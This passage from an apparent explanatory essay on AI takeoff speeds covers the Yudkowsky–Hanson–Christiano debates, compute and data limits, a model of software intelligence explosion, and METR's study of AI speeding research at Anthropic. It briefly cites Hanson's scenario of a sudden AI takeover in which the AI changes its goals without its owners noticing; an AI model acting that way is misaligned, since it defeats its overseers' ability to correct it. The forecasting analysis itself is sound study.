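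Paul Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring a huge gain in those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so they should find the moderately useful versions on the way. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, not to individual brainpower. Our species is about 300,000 years old and spent most of that time hunting and gathering.

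Yudkowsky answered that Christiano had shown only that AI might follow a different curve from evolution's, not that the curve would be smooth. That objection is fair, and the human case proves that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. But it is a single example, and language models, unlike chimpanzees, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so if shared knowledge was what made humans exceptional, AI already has much of that advantage.

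### Computing power waiting for a method

A new method might also arrive when companies already own far more computing power than it needs. Slow chips held back the first neural networks, but a method invented in 2030 could run on the world's largest data centres within months.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, argues that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that they would not have to do that again for a new method. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. A company that already has the machines could skip most of that wait.

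AI Impacts doubts that spare computing power can cause a jump by itself. Someone who writes a better audio player can copy it to millions of computers at once, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, data centre chips already run the best existing AI. A new method would cause a jump only if it were much better than the old one on the same chips, and the spare computing power would then make the jump bigger.

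Computer Go is a small real example. A new search method in 2006 let Go programs make use of faster processors. The programs then improved quickly for years, but they did not jump straight to champion level.

### The flight across the Atlantic

Some abilities improve faster than others, and a machine cannot take over a whole task until its weakest necessary skill is good enough. By then, its other skills may be far beyond human level. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might become much better than people at noticing bicycles long before they are safe enough to drive alone. Cyclists' safety could jump when the cars replace human drivers.

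The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump like this. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But a nonstop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet.

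Over the next sixteen years aircraft gained both speed and range, but their speed had no effect on the Atlantic record because no aeroplane could fly far enough to compete. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours. They flew at around four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record jumped in one day even though aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years.

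Two other facts about the 1919 flights are relevant to AI. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, a US Navy flying boat had crossed in stages by way of the Azores, but with its stops the trip from New York to Lisbon took 19 days, longer than by ship. And Alcock and Brown's record did not change travel straight away. Airlines only started regular transatlantic passenger service by aeroplane in 1939.

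For AI, reliability may play the role of range, because a single mistake can ruin a long task. Learning on the job may be another such skill. After six months in a job, an employee knows the customers, the software and the usual mistakes. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each project without that kind of experience, except for what is in its notes. Genewein and colleagues describe fairly broad agreement that AI will need additions such as continual learning to reach human level.

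A gap of this kind still existed in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the organisation tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The main reply to this argument is that people can often supply the skill a machine lacks. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But a person cannot work at a computer's speed. Even if AI does its share of a project a hundred times as fast as a person would, work that passes back and forth between them still has long stops.

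| Share AI can do | Person's hours | AI's hours | Total hours | Speed compared with a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Automating the last 10 percent of the work speeds it up about elevenfold, more than automating the first 90 percent does. This would look sudden only if the last tenth went quickly. If AI takes ten years to gradually take over the remaining work, the economy will speed up in stages. The change will be abrupt if one new skill, such as lasting memory, lets AI finish taking over thousands of kinds of work in the same month. This seems the most plausible route to a jump, because AI's abilities are already very uneven and several of its strengths are far above human level.

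### Yudkowsky against Hanson and Christiano

Yudkowsky was already arguing for a sharp break in 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. They discussed an imaginary company called UberTool, which expects its costs to fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains, and he thought AI could qualify.

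Hanson sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills that each take work to improve, so he doubts that one project could outpace everyone else combined. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that a single project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three features would be rarer still. He put the chance of a sudden AI takeover at much less than 1 percent, but that scenario also required the AI to change its goals without its owners noticing, so the figure is not his estimate for a jump in ability alone.

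Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that progress will eventually become extremely fast, but he thinks AI will have transformed the world before then, because people can usually build a slightly worse version of something slightly earlier. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the world economy now doubles about every 25 years (growth of about 3 percent a year), and Christiano expects it to double within four years (about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within one (100 percent). People call this view "slow takeoff", although the world economy has never grown at close to 19 percent a year.

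Competition is a large part of the reason. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times as useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay so much for the new guns that value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern. Likewise, if investors can see that AGI would be immensely valuable, they will spend heavily on systems that come close to it, and those systems will arrive earlier.

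Yudkowsky replied that having 95 percent of the parts often brings far less than 95 percent of the effect. The first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did, but a reactor in that state produces hardly any power. He also suggested that no company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth of Amazon. In his view, rules and slow institutions would also hold back weaker AI. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if approval takes months. He therefore expected world output to stay near its trend until an AI became strong enough to get round such barriers, and then to change without warning.

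### What has happened since 2020

The table compares these predictions with what has happened so far. Hanson and Christiano share a column because both expect competition to prevent a sharp break, though Hanson has expected much slower progress.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson and Christiano | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are weaker systems valuable? | Barriers limit their effect | Yes, increasingly so before AGI | OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue |
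| Can one developer get far ahead? | Yes | Unlikely, because rivals stay close | OpenAI roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview within 16 days |
| Does the world economy speed up first? | No | Yes, according to Christiano | Not yet |
| Does one method open many fields? | Yes | Hanson expected many separate parts | One model can prove theorems, write software and control robots |

The first two rows favour Hanson and Christiano. Companies have sold a long series of imperfect systems, and no company has kept a large public lead for long. The third row provides little evidence so far, since Christiano expects rapid economic growth only when AI becomes much more powerful. The last row favours Yudkowsky over Hanson, because a single kind of training has improved many skills that Hanson expected to need separate work.

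Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for predictions to bet on and agreed on only one, about whether AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Christiano's probability as less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as more than 16 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, and Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

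Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours his judgement by a likelihood ratio of about 2. Christiano had written that losing the bet might raise his estimate for a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he had also cautioned that the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in proving theorems by machine.

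The medal also had precursors. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes an OpenAI researcher who listed four mathematics tests in the order that models had mastered them, with problems that take the best humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes. Someone following that series would have been less surprised than Christiano was. But according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI said it had used general-purpose techniques, which fits Yudkowsky's view that one method can lead to progress in many fields.

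None of this can settle whether a sharp break is coming. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that after any breakthrough, people would be able to find smooth precursors to it, so gradual progress up to 2026 is almost as likely on his view as on Christiano's. Several years of world economic growth above 10 percent, with people still in control, would be much stronger evidence for Christiano's view.

### Limits on chips, power, money and data

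AI progress has depended on very fast growth in computing power, and some kinds of growth have already slowed. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates.

| Measure | Growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, 2023 | – | About 6 |
| The same, since 2024 | Doubles every 9 months | 2.5 |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | Doubles every 7 months | 3.3 |
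| Electrical capacity of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | Doubles every 10 months | 2.3 |
| Computing power used to train leading language models, since 2020 | – | About 5 |

The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown fivefold a year, while the world's supply of AI computing power has grown only 2.5-fold. That gap cannot continue forever. At these rates, the largest run's share of the world's capacity would double each year. If the largest run used 1 percent of all AI chips now, its successor in less than seven years would need all of them.

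Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has increased about 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach nine months by around 2027. Beyond that, a company would usually do better to start later with better chips and methods. If run length stopped growing and other trends continued, the yearly increase in compute would fall from about 5-fold to 3.6-fold.

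Data centers and power stations also take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI completed its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical. Meta's much larger Hyperion site is likely to take four or five years. The longer the wait, the more a company has to spend before it knows whether its current models will pay for the next ones.

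These limits probably won't stop progress before 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that planned sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs 500 to 15,000 times the size of GPT-4's. One site of about 1.1 gigawatts already exists and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest models of that year will require hundreds of billions of dollars, which companies could justify if their revenue kept tripling annually. Money may therefore run out before electricity does, especially if investors lose confidence. The supply of some AI chips is also still growing quickly. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's TPUs made with Broadcom, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

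Progress would not stop at once if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better chips multiply computing power per dollar by 1.5, rising investment multiplies total computing power by a further 2.5, and better methods triple what each unit of computing can achieve. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Without the growth in investment, the yearly factor would still be 4.5, though it would probably fall further because researchers need computing power to find better methods.

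Data may be the nearer limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that companies will run out of high-quality text later this decade. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, suggests that text may already be scarce for models trained on 2026's hardware and will probably be very scarce by 2028 to 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that progress will slow after that year because of the shortage of text and slower growth in computing power.

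Models can write their own training text, but training repeatedly on unfiltered output makes them worse. AlphaZero avoided this by searching for better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then training the network on them. Companies can do something similar in mathematics and programming, where software can pick out the correct attempts. A shortage of data might therefore stall other abilities while these two keep improving.

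### Whether current methods lack something essential

General ability could also stall because of limits in the methods themselves, however many chips companies buy. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) released a report on the future of AI research. It had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The panel thought AI still lacked abilities such as long-term planning, generalising beyond the training data, continual learning, memory and dealing with the physical world.

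AI has since made large advances in some of these. Time horizons are several times longer, ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen steeply, and models control robots better, though they still fail often. Continual learning and lasting memory remain unsolved.

These advances do not show that the 76 percent were wrong, because the question was about "current approaches" and companies have since changed their approaches. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which rely heavily on practice tasks, have begun to use at least as much computing power as the original training on text. One could call this either scaling or a new method, and the meaning of the survey's result depends on which.

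Genewein and colleagues also describe a deeper possible limit, the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from concepts that people have already put into words. A model trained on an equally large collection of texts from before Isaac Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. New concepts might require physical experiments, which can go only as fast as the processes they study. The recent proofs in mathematics are only partial evidence against such a barrier, since mathematicians had already stated the problems and defined the terms.

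Other sceptics point to persistent faults. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* describes generative AI as hitting one bottleneck after another, such as the fact that it still makes things up. But a fault can persist for years while becoming less frequent, so its persistence does not show that progress has stopped.

### How a new method can end a stall

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models, and Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. The essay's reply is that a replacement could come soon. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last major breakthrough was T years ago, the chance of still waiting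 after another t years is:

T ÷ (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so the chance of waiting more than another nine years for an equally important idea is 50 percent. The chance of waiting more than three years is 75 percent (9 ÷ (9 + 3)), so the chance that the idea arrives within three years is 25 percent. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance that it arrives within about five years.

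The rule is crude. Counting the reasoning models of 2024 as the last breakthrough would give much earlier dates, and another idea as important as the transformer might still not be enough for AGI. But the calculation does show that the need for a new method is a poor reason to be confident that AGI is decades away.

According to the essay, the next method will probably start where language models level off and improve at the same rate, because companies will already have candidates to try. A less smooth transition could produce both a stall and a jump. The invented scores below are for an old method near its limit and a new one whose score doubles every year.

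| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 89 | 90 |
| New method | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Best available | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 128 | 256 |

Someone who follows only the best score sees progress nearly stop by year 5, then sees the score rise by 40 points in year 6. At the latest rate of 3 points a year, that gain would have taken more than 13 years, so AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of about 12 years. Measured against the average gain since year 1, the discontinuity is only about three years. Nothing unusual happened to the new method in year 6, and anyone tracking it could have predicted when the jump would come.

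Real companies would probably notice a method that doubled every year and move their chips to it before year 6, which would shorten the stall. But outsiders might not hear of it, and many promising methods fail when researchers scale them up. Public scores alone can't show whether a stall is temporary or permanent.

Opinion has swung between these readings in recent years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how people came to expect AGI much sooner after the first reasoning models, grew sceptical during 2025, and returned to expecting it soon, even more strongly, in early 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, AI became a bit more useful every month during these swings.

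## Whether AI that does AI research would make progress explosive

Shortages of data and gaps in current methods hold AI back only until researchers find ways round them, and AI systems now do part of those researchers' work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

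Good expected someone to build such a machine before 2000. He was wrong about the date, which doesn't affect his argument, but a gap in his reasoning weakens it. A machine that can design a better one might take ten years to do so, and its successor might take twenty because the easy improvements are gone. Progress would then slow down even though every machine was a better engineer than any human. An explosion requires the machines' research ability to grow faster than the difficulty of their problems.

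### A model of self-improving software

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) puts these two forces into a simple model. The model starts with AI that can do every task in AI research, running on a fixed stock of chips, so any further progress has to come from software. Eth and Davidson count training methods, network designs, data and the tools around an AI model as software. If progress still accelerates under these assumptions, an explosion would not depend on factories making new chips quickly.

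Suppose the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough good ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so the same chips can now run two. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write all six. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If each doubling instead needed only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings would take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one.

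The returns parameter, r, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. To double performance, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the effort behind each new doubling grows by the same factor. Meanwhile, the previous doubling has given the company twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

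2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, each doubling of performance takes as long as the last, so performance grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the boost from adding AI researchers fades.

The table shows how long it takes to reach a given number of doublings if the first takes six months. The 80 percent column corresponds to an r of about 1.5, and the 110 percent column to an r of about 0.9.

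| Doublings | Total improvement | Months if each takes 80% as long as the last | Months if each takes the same time | Months if each takes 110% as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 20 | 30 | 37 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 27 | 60 | 96 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 29.7 | 120 | 344 |

In the 80 percent column, even an endless series of doublings would finish within 30 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.8)), a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, with first discussing it in 1985 as a possible result of AI self-improvement.

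Real software progress could not follow that column to the end. The twentieth doubling would take less than three days and the fortieth about 45 minutes, while training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also shortens training and experiments, so the delay could shrink as progress speeds up. But any useful computation needs some minimum number of operations, so efficiency cannot keep doubling forever on the same chips. As software nears that limit, r would fall below 1 and progress would slow, forming an S-curve. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. An explosion that ended after ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better, and one that ended after thirty would make it about a billion times better.

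Progress could still be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and guess that a huge workforce of AI systems doing research might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r was 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year. They think leading AI systems improve at roughly this rate today from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. In this scenario, the systems being improved would already be able to do all AI research.

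The size of that workforce is uncertain. Eth and Davidson calculate that the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expect the number to reach millions. But the first system able to replace human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computation each copy needed.

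### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If effort doubles twice while software efficiency doubles three times, r is 1.5. Epoch AI has made such estimates for several fields. For image recognition, it used the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. The table gives the central estimates that Eth and Davidson cite, with the pace each would imply in their model.

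| Field | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | 77% |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard form | 3.5 | 61% |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Its plausible range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a fading boost or a rapid acceleration. They also mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that found an r at least as high for language models. They think r is probably above 1, partly because these estimates measure only efficiency and leave out new abilities, which they consider more important.

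The estimates also have a serious weakness in the other direction. They attribute all the progress to the growing number of researchers, although each researcher also got far more computing power for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, some of those gains would disappear. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later model from Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's work, treats thinking and experiments as separate inputs. If the two inputs matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would raise research effort by only 41 percent. Even with r at 1.4, each software doubling would then take 16 percent longer than the last, so progress would slow down instead of exploding.

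Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that the progress each researcher produces halves about every 13 years in the American economy. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

However, r can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling, because the model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The 18-fold rise in effort was a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so r was nearly 5. For the American economy as a whole, research effort grew much faster than productivity, so r was well below 1. AI software could resemble either case. The available estimates lean towards a value above 1, but they come mostly from other kinds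 of software and depend on an uncertain assumption about computing power.

### METR's study of Anthropic

AI already helps with AI research, so its effect on the pace of progress may already be visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to detect this effect. The evaluators worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks from August to late October and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw test results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and the company's analyses. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

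METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was less precise in its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

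METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which removes one obvious explanation for the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The AI Futures Project used the same figure when it brought its forecasts forward in November.

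Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what had caused the speed-up might help other developers go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR reported that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

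METR's estimate of the speed-up depends on how the scores are analysed and which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement at other work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. A commenter who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points quite well, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from one very large model.

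*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different cause, which is that Anthropic may have expanded its training of reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's models did the same only in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the record score should by now be rising at four times its original rate, but each company has had only one such speedup.

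METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. OpenAI's figures also give nostalgebraist some support. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate for the industry since late 2024. That is only 17 percent faster, at a company whose researchers also use AI heavily. But most of the growth in that use came after May 2026, too late to have much effect on a rate measured from August 2025.

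Even if AI did cause most of the doubling at Anthropic, an explosion wouldn't necessarily follow. Extra research effort speeds up progress at first whether r is 2 or 0.5. The difference appears later, when progress either keeps accelerating or slows again, and METR had only about a year of data from after the change. The study is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but it provides little evidence about the value of r.

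### How much research AI does on its own

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In November, *Research acceleration* reported success rates for the agents that OpenAI's staff use. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 percent of those to launch them, and 25 percent of those to write the code that runs finished models.

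Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these success rates can change even if the models don't. The rates will rise if staff learn what agents do badly and stop asking for it, and fall if staff start assigning more ambitious tasks. OpenAI warns about this problem. It makes a precise rate of improvement hard to calculate from the figures.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such company data to argue that tests greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast from METR's time horizons. In October, the agents succeeded about half the time at tasks of two to four hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tests in February. The tasks differ, and real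 assignments are often vague, but so is much of the work in research.

People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI interviewed staff about its two latest flagship models, and they credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. A researcher still felt better than AI at picking promising ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

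Anthropic measures automation by who leads the work, using a scale based on one from Epoch AI, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. At one level, AI and people collaborate, and at the next, AI leads a task from start to finish while people supervise. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at one of these two levels. Anthropic said Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, according to Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic, çalışmalarının önemli bir kısmının Claude odaklı olduğunu vurguladı*.

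The 26 percent is an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't weight work by how much it contributes to progress. The acceleration METR measured began in October 2025, but four months later Claude was leading almost none of the research. The early part of the speed-up must therefore have come from AI assisting people, from something unrelated to AI's help, or from both. Any effect of AI-led research would show mainly in models that Anthropic finished after the summer.

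Choosing good experiments is expected to be one of the last skills at which AI matches people. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said that agents still lacked "research taste" and that their output needed close review before anyone scaled it up. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

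This skill matters to the model of self-improvement because experiments are the input that AI researchers cannot simply copy. A team that learns as much from half the computing power has, in effect, twice as many chips for research. Agents failed at a broader version of the job in August, when reviewers rejected both of their papers on open-ended questions, though those agents ran on an older, weaker model.

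### Bottlenecks

Anthropic's code output has grown much faster than its models have improved. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing more than 90 percent of the contributions. METR estimates that the pace of progress has about doubled. If both figures are roughly right, most of the extra code does not lead to faster progress.

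Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains in a METR (2026) note why an earlier eightfold rise in code at Anthropic may have raised researchers' output by much less. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that more code can partly make up for less of their other work. Under a common formula from economics, each researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other assumptions gave factors of 2.3 to 2.9. The true gain could be smaller because AI often writes longer programs to do the same job. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

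Research also needs computing power, so the company's progress speeds up less than its researchers' output does. If researchers and computing power matter equally and the chips stay the same, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.7. This happens to match the effect of AI calculated from METR's assessment, but that is weak support for either number because the equal weighting is a guess.

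People's reports of their own gains tend to be much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR judged the polls to be very weak evidence. In a wider METR (2026) survey from the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

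A similar loss can occur in commercial software. People have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and customers have to want the result. An AI company does not need customers to find a better training method, so the loss there may be smaller. But someone still has to choose and check the experiments, and the experiments still have to run. TechRadar reports that agents have cut the time OpenAI's researchers need to test experimental tools from several days to one, but cautions that more research activity does not by itself show faster progress.

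Bottlenecks of this kind can also disappear. If AI speeds up coding, the slowest remaining step becomes the most valuable one to automate. Codex's suggestions for GPT-6.2 Astra are a sign that AI is starting to help with ideas too. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

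Computing power is the hardest bottleneck for software to overcome. When OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. They valued the agents highly, but would not trade most of their chips for them. Better algorithms can reduce the need for chips, however. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result has been falling about sixfold a year for modern AI models, twice the rate they use in their own forecast. This makes an explosion driven by software more plausible, because a company can gain more without ever-larger training runs.

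But researchers found those algorithms while their companies were adding chips. The experiments that led to a model's design may have used far more computing power than its final training run. If so, final runs that use little computing power do not show that research could continue at the same speed on a fixed stock of chips. No leading company has tried this, since they all kept adding chips in 2026, so the record so far cannot show how much of the recent pace AI researchers could sustain without more chips.

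## How to estimate the chance of a sudden jump

An estimate of the chance that AI will suddenly improve needs a metric, a minimum size for the jump and a time period. Without these, two forecasters who both say "10 percent" may have different events in mind, and nobody can later tell which of them was right.

A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much detail such a question needs. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters considered "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better methods. They estimated the chance that it would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. METR still saw signs that some participants had understood the terms differently.

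That question is about a threefold acceleration, which could happen smoothly, so its answers do not give the chance of a sudden jump. One possible question about a jump is whether any single model released before the end of 2031 will score at least 28 points above the existing trend on a fixed version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The record score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a 28-point jump would equal about two years of progress at once. For comparison, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 added about 4.7 points.

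### From historical rates to a probability

AI Impacts calculated how often its 38 historical trends had a large, robust jump, meaning a clear break from the trend worth at least a century of earlier progress. It gives one rate per year and another per new data point. If every year or data point carries the same independent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one in n tries is:

1 − (1 − rate)^n

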